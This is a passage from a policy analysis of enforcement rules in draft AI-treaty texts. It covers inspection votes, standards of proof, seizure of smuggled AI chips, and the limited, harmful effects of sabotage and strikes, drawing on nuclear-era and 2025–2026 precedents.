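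Article X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only "a majority of the Executive Council", which probably means 8 of the 15 members. Article III is less clear. It requires "a majority" and sets a quorum of two-thirds, or ten members. If this means a majority of those present, six votes could be enough. A final text should specify whether the majority is of all members or of those present.

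Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state, unless the Council changes the limit. Negotiators will probably argue about this figure more than any other. As Daley recounts, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each figure was a political judgment, rather than a seismological one, about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying it would risk. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

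In the hypothetical case above, agencies flag 14% of suspected sites. Twenty inspections would then cover every flagged site in a country with up to about 140 suspected sites. If all 1,000 suspected sites were in one country, 20 inspections would cover only a seventh of the flagged ones. A violator's ally could use up the quota by requesting inspections of harmless sites, if the Council allowed it. Inspections that the Council later judges abusive should not count towards the limit.

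Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could veto the other's inspections. For the first three years, each had the right to carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year on the other's territory. These covered only sites on an agreed list, so the arrangement would need extending to undeclared data centres, but it suits a council of two much better than consensus does.

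### Who can stop an inspection elsewhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* makes inspections much harder to block. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

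According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators of the test-ban treaty argued for a long time over whether to copy this "red-light" system. Some governments wanted a "green light" instead, under which nobody could inspect without a vote in favour, and the negotiators settled on a version of that. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. After the inspectors' first progress report from the country, they could carry on unless a majority of the Council voted to stop them.

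The IAEA can seek a special inspection without a request from another state. Under its standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency can seek access to additional places if it considers its information inadequate, but it must first consult the state concerned. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it at once.

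North Korea tested this procedure in 1993, in a case that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for inspections that begin with intelligence gathered by a state. Samples inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two sites nearby that appeared to contain the waste. In February, Blix, who then headed the IAEA, asked for a special inspection, and the Board backed him. North Korea called the sites military, refused, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to reconsider, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

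The evidence was much better than the evidence against Iraq a decade later, because laboratory samples and satellite images are independent of each other. But the inspectors never got the access they asked for, and the refusal itself had few consequences.

| | November draft | September draft | Chemical convention | Test-ban treaty | IAEA special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Consensus of the Council | Majority of the Council | Automatic, unless three-quarters object | 30 of 51 votes | The agency asks, and the Board can demand access |
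| Time to decide | Not specified | Not specified | 12 hours | 96 hours | Not specified |
| Arrival or access | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call | Same | Host has at least 12 hours' notice of arrival | Arrival within 6 days of the request | After consultation with the state |
| Limit | 20 a year in one state | Same | No annual limit | One at a time in one state | No annual limit |
| Penalty for an abusive request | None | None | Possible payment of costs | Costs, loss of the right to request, loss of a Council seat | Does not arise |

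### Abusive requests

A state can use inspections to harass a competitor or look at its technology, so treaties usually contain some deterrent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must not make unfounded requests for inspection. After each inspection the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, the Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost, which is hardly a penalty for a rich government.

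The test-ban treaty is stricter. If its Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also temporarily suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. The Council can impose these measures without asking the full membership.

Articles X and XI of the AI drafts contain no such penalties. The September draft could adopt all three from the test-ban treaty. In the November draft, they would hardly work against the United States or China, since either could veto its own punishment, and the Council, which has only two members, can't suspend one of them.

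Requests for an explanation also need some control. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) warns that the test-ban treaty's clarification stage, which comes before any inspection, could allow a flood of vexatious requests. The AI drafts have the same weakness, because any party can demand explanations as often as it likes. Drafters could let the technical body combine repeated requests about the same site and answer them once.

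However, heavy penalties also deter states from raising honest suspicions that might be wrong. In the hypothetical case, two-thirds of well-founded suspicions turn out to be wrong. A state should lose its rights only if it invented the evidence or knew it was false, and never merely because inspectors found nothing.

### Why nobody has used the chemical convention's inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The rule for voting on such requests strongly favours the accuser, so it can't explain why none has been made.

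Syria is the most discussed missed opportunity to request an inspection. On 7 April 2018, a chemical attack killed people in the town of Douma, and a week later the United States, Britain and France launched missiles at three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection first. Russia, Syria's ally, could not have blocked the request on its own. The paper also questions the choice of one target, the Barzah research centre in Damascus, where inspectors had seen nothing that broke the convention when they visited the previous November.

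Governments rarely explain why they didn't use a procedure, so the reasons are partly guesswork. One is secrecy, because the accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or the quality of its satellites. The host has secrets to protect too. The Office of Justice Programs describes an expert workshop on these inspections, which heard that Britain had held trials at its own government facilities to test ways of protecting sensitive information.

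The accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. An inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, and a competent violator may have moved the evidence. The violator could then claim that the inspectors had cleared it. A request is a public accusation, which damages relations and invites a request in return, so a government may prefer to raise its doubts in private. The longer governments go without requesting an inspection, the more extreme a request looks.

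All of these reasons would apply to AI. An accuser with strong intelligence and long-range missiles might skip the inspection, as the three governments did in Syria, and Article XII would allow this unless drafters made the dispute procedure compulsory. The treaty could also require a few inspections of undeclared sites in every major AI country each year, some of them chosen at random, so that an inspection would no longer imply an accusation.

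### What standard fits which measure

International courts have no single standard of proof, but they require stronger evidence for more serious accusations. In 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence. In a 2007 genocide case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges. "Credible evidence" is a much weaker standard than the court applied in either case.

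The drafters' view of ASI, by contrast, favors acting on weaker evidence. Suppose *p* is the chance that a site is guilty, *L* the harm from leaving a violation alone and *D* the harm from attacking an innocent site. An attack then does more good than harm if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. *L* has to be more than about twice *D* if *p* is 32%, but only more than a ninth of *D* if *p* is 90%. If a government takes *L* to be human extinction, almost any suspicion is enough to justify an attack by this test.

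This calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Most violations would be far from producing ASI, so the choice is usually between attacking today and attacking some days later with better evidence. *L* is then only the harm from the delay. *D* may also be very large if the innocent site belongs to a nuclear power. A high standard of proof therefore makes sense unless the project is nearly finished, and a state that claims it is should have to provide evidence of that too.

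The standard should rise with the harm that a mistake would do. One possible scale is:

| Measure | Standard | What would usually meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Reasonable suspicion | One source of any kind |
| Challenge inspection | Credible information about a named site | One source that the technical body has checked |
| Sanctions | More likely than not | Two independent sources, or one source and a refusal to admit inspectors |
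| Seizure, or sabotage that only interrupts a training run | Clear and convincing | An inspectors' finding, or a refusal and two independent sources |
| Destructive sabotage or a strike | Fully conclusive | An inspectors' finding that a second source confirms, or an open violation |

Refusing an inspection is some evidence of a violation, but weaker evidence than people usually assume. If 80% of violators would refuse, and 20% of innocent states would too, perhaps because the site is military, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt for a flagged site from 32% to about 65%. That might justify sanctions, but about one in three of the flagged sites that refused would still be innocent. North Korea refused because it had something to hide, but Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though, by the end, it had almost nothing left to hide.

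The standard in the last row of the scale is hard to meet against a non-party or a state that has expelled the inspectors. In those cases, drafters could accept several independent sources, including at least one on what the chips are doing, as long as no innocent explanation fits the evidence. Gathering this evidence would sometimes give a violator more time. Those who think any delay could be fatal will want a lower standard, and they should say openly how many mistaken attacks they would accept.

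Someone also has to judge whether the evidence meets the standard. In the November draft, the technical body gives all its evidence to the United States and China, and each makes its own assessment. Other parties have no right to the same material. Some negotiators of the test-ban treaty also worried about unequal access, because they thought the few states with good satellites would use their national technical means selectively. The compromise let those states base an inspection request on their own technical data, but the Council would see the data before it voted.

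The test-ban treaty also forbids its secretariat to judge compliance, leaving that to governments. Inspectors report only facts. The host has 48 hours to comment on the draft report, inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations, and every party to the treaty receives the final version. An AI treaty could go slightly further and have the technical body report how reliable each piece of evidence is and which pieces share a source. A few of its analysts would need access to the original intelligence, under rules that also kept inspection data from military planners. The Council or the acting state would still decide what to do, but it could no longer present one informant's claims as coming from three people, or leave out specialists' disagreements.

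## Seizing chips

Seizing chips is the natural middle course between sanctions, which may work too slowly to stop a violator, and air strikes, which can't be undone. An enforcing state that seizes the wrong chips can return them. But unlike bombing, seizure gives that state the hardware, perhaps with a forbidden AI model still stored on it.

Article XII allows seizure but doesn't specify who holds the chips afterwards or when the owner gets them back. Whether a seizure is lawful depends mainly on where the chips are and who has agreed to it.

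| Where the chips are | Position without an AI treaty | What new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| In port or at an airport | The local state can search and seize under its own customs law | Matching customs offences in every country |
| On the high seas | The ship's flag state must usually agree | Advance consent from parties, or a Security Council resolution |
| In a consenting state | Its police can act, or invite foreign help | National laws on taking private property |
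| Surrendered on the Executive Council's order | No such power exists | The power itself, and rules on where the chips go |
| In an unwilling state | Unlawful without self-defence or Security Council authorisation | Probably nothing that a treaty alone can supply |

### The *So San*

In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped a cargo ship, the *So San*, in the Arabian Sea. American intelligence had tracked it from North Korea. The ship flew no flag, and someone had painted over its name. Spanish forces boarded it and found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles legally, and two days after the boarding the United States let the ship go. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said there was authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment".

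The search was fairly easy to justify. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or a lack of nationality. But no rule prohibited North Korea from selling the missiles or Yemen from buying them.

An AI treaty would solve only part of this problem. Under Article VI of both drafts, the technical body must authorise any sale of AI chips. It would normally refuse a sale to a non-party, so a party that sold them anyway would be in breach. But if one non-party sold chips to another, neither would have breached the treaty, and an enforcing state would be in the same position as the United States in 2002.

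The drafts also apply the seizure power to covered clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a crate of three eight-chip servers would qualify but a crate of two would not. A smuggler could stay under the threshold by moving 1,000 H100s in 63 shipments of at most 16 chips each. Article XII's list of measures is open, so a state could argue that it may seize smaller loads too, but dropping the threshold for unregistered chips in transit would be clearer.

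Many chips will travel by air rather than by sea. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in their servers weigh around 16 tonnes. A large cargo plane can carry several times that. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In practice, customs officers will have to find these chips on the ground.

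### How governments stop smuggled chips now

Police and customs officers already seize AI chips under national law. The United States requires a licence to export the most advanced ones to China and prosecutes people who evade the rule. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that authorities had seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. The owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said participants had relabelled chips with the name of a fake company.

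On the day of that announcement, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell H200s to approved customers in China. An H200 can therefore be contraband or a legal export depending on its licence, and a search team can't tell which by looking at it.

Smugglers often send chips through a third country. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with exporting NVIDIA chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors said that about 400 A100s, an older model, had got through, and that law enforcement had stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that they used dummy servers to fool auditors. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required anyone exporting or transhipping American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice.

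American officials also want chips to report where they are. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, proposed making them compulsory for exported chips. One method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and the chip returns a signed answer. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This works only while the chip is online and its security is intact. Scher and colleagues think that tracking through firmware, the software built into a chip, would work mainly against individuals and companies, because a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. If a chip stops answering, inspectors have a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling.

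American export controls are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. An AI treaty would need Chinese customs officers to enforce the same rules as American officers, including against Chinese companies.

### Boarding with the flag state's consent

The *So San* affair helped prompt the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush launched in May 2003. Its members pledge to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. The initiative is not a treaty and gives nobody a new right to board a ship. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, but China has not. In its best-known case, the owner of the *BBC China* agreed in October 2003 to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya's nuclear programme.

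The United States has also signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest ship registries. Extending these agreements to AI chips would cover a large part of the world's merchant fleet without a global negotiation.

The most detailed procedure is in the *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2005), which adds to the SUA Convention, a treaty against terrorism and other violence at sea. A state that suspects a ship must ask the flag state to confirm the ship's nationality and then to authorise a search. The flag state can agree, search the ship itself, take part in a joint search or refuse. Nobody may board under this procedure without the flag state's express permission.

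A flag state can opt for a looser rule by notifying the International Maritime Organization that others may board its ships if it doesn't respond within four hours of acknowledging a request, or that they have general permission to board. Either notice is advance consent, as under Article XII, but the government gives up much less because it permits only a search and can withdraw the notice at any time.

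Permission to search a ship doesn't let the searchers keep what they find. If they find evidence of an offence, the flag state may let them detain the ship and cargo until it sends instructions, but the flag state keeps the right to prosecute and confiscate. Denmark's declaration, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, is narrower, because Denmark agrees only not to complain that a boarding it authorised infringed Danish sovereignty. A state that let foreign inspectors into a data centre could limit its consent in the same way.

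The protocol's cargo offences cover explosives, radioactive material, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and the means of making them, but not AI chips as such. A chip bound for an illegal training run would be covered only if someone intended to use it for such a weapon. An AI treaty could borrow the protocol's procedure and define its own offence, such as carrying AI chips without a certificate from the technical body. That would be far easier to prove than an intention to build ASI, and a boarding party could check the certificate against the chips' serial numbers.

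### Boarding without consent

The Security Council can override a flag state, as it did in 2016 for arms bound for Libya. Resolution 2292, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Inspection of Suspected Embargo-Breaking Vessels off Libya’s Coast* (2016), let states inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the arms embargo. They first had to make good-faith efforts to get the flag state's consent, but could go ahead if those efforts failed. If they found banned arms, they had to seize and dispose of them, for instance by destroying them, storing them or sending them to a country that was neither the origin nor the destination.

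The inspecting state also had to send the Council's sanctions committee a prompt written report explaining why it had searched the ship, how it had sought consent and what it had found. The committee then informed the flag state. An AI treaty should require the same, since a government may tell a committee things that it would leave out of a public statement.

The permission didn't apply to warships or other vessels with sovereign immunity, so a government could have moved its cargo on a naval ship. Political pressure could also stop a search that the resolution allowed. In November 2020 a German team from the European Union's Libya mission boarded a Turkish freighter, the *Roseline A*, after Turkey didn't answer a request for consent in time. Turkey then objected, and the team abandoned the search.

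Support for the measure has also varied. The 2016 vote was unanimous, although Russia complained of a "hidden agenda" and China insisted on respect for flag states' jurisdiction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Security Council Renews Measures to Implement Arms Embargo Against Libya* (2024) reports that only nine members voted for renewal that year, the minimum needed to pass a resolution. In 2025 the Council renewed the permission twice, for six months each time. Russia and China abstained both times, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Renews Arms Embargo on Libya for Six Months* (2025) and its *Adopting resolution 2804 (2025), Security Council Renews Permission to Inspect Vessels* (2025). Short renewals give governments a regular chance to end a power that is being abused, but the power could also lapse during a crisis. A resolution on AI chips could let a search already under way continue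 after the permission expires.

### Chips on land

A government that finds illegal chips on its own territory needs no foreign permission to take them, but it may have to pay the owner. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They also suggest buying chips, or offering cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities. Owners could keep using the chips remotely for permitted work. Under these schemes, the government would need to confiscate chips only from people who hide them or refuse to cooperate.

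The second route on land is an order from the Executive Council, under Article XI, to surrender AI hardware. The clause doesn't specify who receives the hardware, by what date, or whether the owner loses it for good. Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* is more precise about states that leave the treaty. They must either move all covered clusters and chip-making equipment out of their territory to a place under agency-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. The drafters could apply the same rule to violators and add a deadline.

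Syria's surrender of its chemical weapons is a useful precedent for an order to surrender chips. In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons required Syria to give up its arsenal. Syria agreed under an American threat of air strikes, and by June 2014 foreign ships had carried away the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. Inspectors later found signs that the declaration was incomplete. An order to surrender chips would likewise be most reliable for those already on the technical body's register.

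If the state refuses, taking the chips means sending in troops, which could be more violent than a strike. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills 1,250 eight-chip servers, and soldiers would have to hold the building while technicians removed the servers, perhaps for days and under attack. Armed seizure on another state's territory should therefore require the same "fully conclusive" evidence as a strike. The lower standard for seizure should apply only where the territorial or flag state consents or the Security Council has authorised the search.

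### What a seizure clause must settle

The acting state is a poor choice to hold the chips while the case is decided, because it could use them. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s are worth about $300 million, and a government in an AI race might value them even more. Paragraph 5 of Article XII bans resource extraction as a pretext, but that phrase may not cover computers. A better rule would send the chips to a state with no stake in the dispute and have the technical body keep them sealed and switched off.

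The custody clause also has to fit with Article V. In the November draft, the technical body must approve any transfer of chips in advance. An emergency exception would probably cover seizures, but the text should make this explicit. Article V also forbids parties to destroy chips without oversight, while Article XII lets them destroy AI hardware in a military action. Under these articles, a state that seized chips could arguably destroy them on the spot. The clause should allow this only if there is an immediate risk that the violator will recapture them.

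The seizing state should list the chips at the scene in the same detail as the technical body's register, with the owner or a host official present if possible. The owner, the host official and the technical body should all get copies of the list. Someone should also test a sample of the machines, because a simple count would not have caught the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

Chips lose the data in their working memory when they lose power, but the drives in the same racks may hold customers' records, trade secrets and trained models. If the accusation is correct, one of those models may be the dangerous AI that the treaty forbids, and a seizing state that copied it would then have that AI itself. The clause should therefore require the seizing state to seal the drives without copying them. The technical body could then search them for evidence of a violation under the confidentiality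 rules in Article X, return unrelated data, and destroy an illegal model once the Council no longer needed it as evidence.

Article XII doesn't provide for returning anything that is seized. The Libya sanctions are a recent precedent for including returns, since Resolution 2819 of April 2026 allows measures that include returning illicit oil cargoes, according to the energy news service MEES (2026). A state that seizes chips should have to return them at its own expense unless the Council confirms the violation within, say, 30 days. Delay is expensive for the owner because AI chips typically last only a few years. Under the November draft, however, the United States or China could block confirmation when the chips were seized from it, so drafters would have to exclude the accused state from that vote.

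A confirmed violation need not always lead to forfeiture. If a company broke the rules by mistake and its government cooperated, the chips could go to a monitored facility, where the company could keep using them for permitted work. Chips from a deliberate attempt to build ASI should be destroyed under supervision or kept in custody permanently.

Article 110(3) of the Law of the Sea Convention entitles a ship boarded on suspicion to compensation for any loss if the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it. The owner doesn't have to show that the boarding party was careless. The SUA protocol has a similar rule and also makes states liable for measures that are unlawful or go further than reasonably required, even if the suspicion was correct. A seizure clause should adopt both rules and cover loss of use as well as damage.

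Such claims could be common. If intelligence about shipments were as unreliable as in the earlier example of suspected sites, about two out of three flagged cargoes would be innocent. But the payments would be modest if the seizing state returned the chips quickly. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, holding 1,000 for 30 days would cost the owner about $1.4 million in lost rent, less than 5% of what the chips are worth. The seizing state should pay first, so that the owner doesn't have to wait, and could then recover part of the money from any government that supplied false intelligence.

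## What sabotage and strikes achieve, and whom they harm

Sabotage and strikes are harder to undo than a seizure, so anyone who authorises them needs to know how much delay they would cause and whom they would hurt. The best evidence on delay comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, separating peacetime attacks from raids during wars between states. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. The wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The sample is small, and each estimate of delay depends on a guess about how fast the programme would have progressed without the attack.

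### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it started operating. The raid took less than two minutes, and all the pilots returned. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, says this attack and Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor delayed the two countries' programmes for much longer than technical problems would have. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay to Iraq's programme at up to 15 years.

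Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq very little. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. The Iraqis expected about 2 kilograms a year from it, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool some 1,200 times while French technicians worked on the site. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as the technicians noticed.

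The attack also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He brought back his leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, and hid the new work elsewhere.

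Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon anyway. USC Dornsife quotes her description of the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter dates Iraq's ambition to before the raid, because in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. That order does not establish that a working programme existed.

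Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. He credits the raid, which made Iraq switch from plutonium to enriching uranium. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists hadn't solved several other problems of bomb design by then, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid. The head of the programme expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, but the war stopped him.

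Israel destroyed the reactor, but the time needed to replace a building is a poor measure of how long an attack delays a project. A government can switch to another method or spend more money, and an attack gives it a reason to do both.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to attack Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, came to light in 2010. Morton, in a history of the operation, gives an estimate that it ruined nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges. If the others kept running, a year's enrichment would have taken about six weeks longer. US officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in the student journal Inquiries. A delay that long would require other causes, such as long stoppages while engineers looked for the fault.

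In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) found the evidence of damage from Stuxnet "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judged that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She thinks Stuxnet may have helped Iran. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she explains that it made the Iranians protect their facilities better, while the rest of the world worried less about the nuclear programme because it believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

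The Cato Institute quotes political scientist Jon Lindsay's conclusion that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" in Iran's rate of uranium enrichment at best. It adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth shows that the sabotage did not stop the programme, though the stockpile might have grown even faster without it. Lindsay also argues that the complexity of weapons like Stuxnet makes cyberattack harder, and defence easier, than people generally assume.

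Stuxnet also spread well beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet was built to damage only particular industrial equipment, so most owners just had to remove it. Nobody is known to have died. An AI developer that breaks a treaty uses much the same chips and software as competitors that comply, so malware that spread beyond its data centre might do more harm.

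### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later, reporters obtained an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months. The director of the CIA then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, thought Iran could enrich some uranium again within months. In early July, the Pentagon estimated that the programme had been delayed by close to two years.

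These estimates measure different delays, so they conflict less than they seem to. Iran could restart a few centrifuges in months and still need years to rebuild an underground plant. A treaty body that reports on a strike should specify whether it means the time needed to repair the site, to resume the work or to reach the forbidden capability.

The uranium mattered at least as much as the buildings. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA could not verify afterwards how much had survived or where it was, and it still couldn't when the United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, in February 2026. They attacked partly over the nuclear programme, even though the US government had claimed that the first strikes obliterated it. The second war makes it impossible to know how long the first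 strikes alone would have delayed the programme.

Iranian authorities said that more than 1,000 people died in Iran during the twelve days of fighting in June 2025. About 30 died in Israel. Many of the Israeli strikes hit targets unrelated to nuclear sites, so these figures don't measure the harm from bombing a few buildings. But the fighting shows that an attack on a weapons programme can become a larger war within hours.

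### What a strike would do to an AI project

A strike on a data centre would destroy chips, and the delay depends mostly on how many the violator has left. The table below is for a project with six months of computation to go that can spread its work over the remaining chips but can't get new ones.

| Share of chips destroyed | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 months | About 3 weeks |
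| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 5 years | 4.5 years |

A strike that misses one large site may therefore achieve very little. Resupply matters even more. Destroying 90% of the violator's chips would delay it by four and a half years if it replaced none of them, but by less than three months if it replaced them all after three months.

The nuclear cases support the same conclusion. Iraq never got its reactor back because France declined to rebuild it. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that strikes work best against states at an early stage, which may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and may speed up its programme instead. Supply controls probably do more than bombing to make a delay last, so a middle power that imports its AI chips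 could lose years if the treaty's members refuse to sell it more. China, which is building its own chip industry, would recover sooner.

The trained model is much harder to destroy. Developers save copies of its parameters regularly during training. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in the usual 16-bit format. That fits on one ordinary drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it to another city in under half an hour. If a copy survives, the developer loses only the work done since that copy was saved and can resume as soon as it finds other chips.

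A strike may come too late once training is complete, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. About 25 H100s have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model. If the developer compressed it to a quarter of its size, seven would be enough, fewer than half the number in the smallest covered cluster. The problem is similar to that of Iran's missing uranium, except that a model can also be copied.

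Bombing an AI company's data centre would also leave its researchers with everything they had learned. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. After an attack, these researchers might find a method that needed fewer chips, just as Iraq's scientists found another route to a bomb.

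Hiding would hinder an AI project more than it hindered Iraq. With current methods, chips that train a model together need very fast connections, so splitting a cluster among small sites slows training. But a government that expected another strike might accept slower training to make the project harder to find.

*Attacking the Atom* also finds that the attacks that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the threat was imminent. International law offers the least support for an attack at that stage. For AI, the equivalent would be bombing a data centre while it was still being built, when the evidence that its owner wanted ASI would be weakest.

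Even a short delay can be useful if other governments use it, for example, to cut off chip supplies or negotiate the inspectors' return. Braut-Hegghammer similarly argues in the Belfer Center brief that strikes may backfire in the long run unless someone also addresses the target's security concerns. A state that asks for permission to strike should therefore have to say what it expects to happen during the delay.

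### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The first good evidence of what happens when someone attacks a large commercial data centre came in March 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

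According to the AWS statement in Fortune (2026), drones "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites meant to back each other up. Customers who follow the standard advice spread their systems over two or more zones so that a fire at one does not take them offline. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, this broke the standard recovery plans. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services in the region were down early on.

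The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that financial institutions were affected. None of these accounts gives the number of people who lost a service, and a reliable count would be difficult because each AWS customer has its own users.

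AWS first expected restoration to take at least a day. By 3 March, it expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drones and missiles later hit the sites again. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later reported that AWS's status page indicated repairs would take months.

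The attacks suggest that cheap weapons can close a data centre for months without destroying most of its computers, since they cannot run without power or cooling. This would help an enforcing state that wants to limit the destruction. But AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI developer with chips elsewhere could do the same. The people least able to move were those who relied on a local bank or payment app and did not know where it kept its servers.

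### When a data centre is a lawful target

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main treaty rules on protecting civilians from attack. China has joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Its central rules still bind those three as customary law, although governments disagree on the details. The rules apply however the fighting began, so an enforcing state must obey them even if it had the right to use force.

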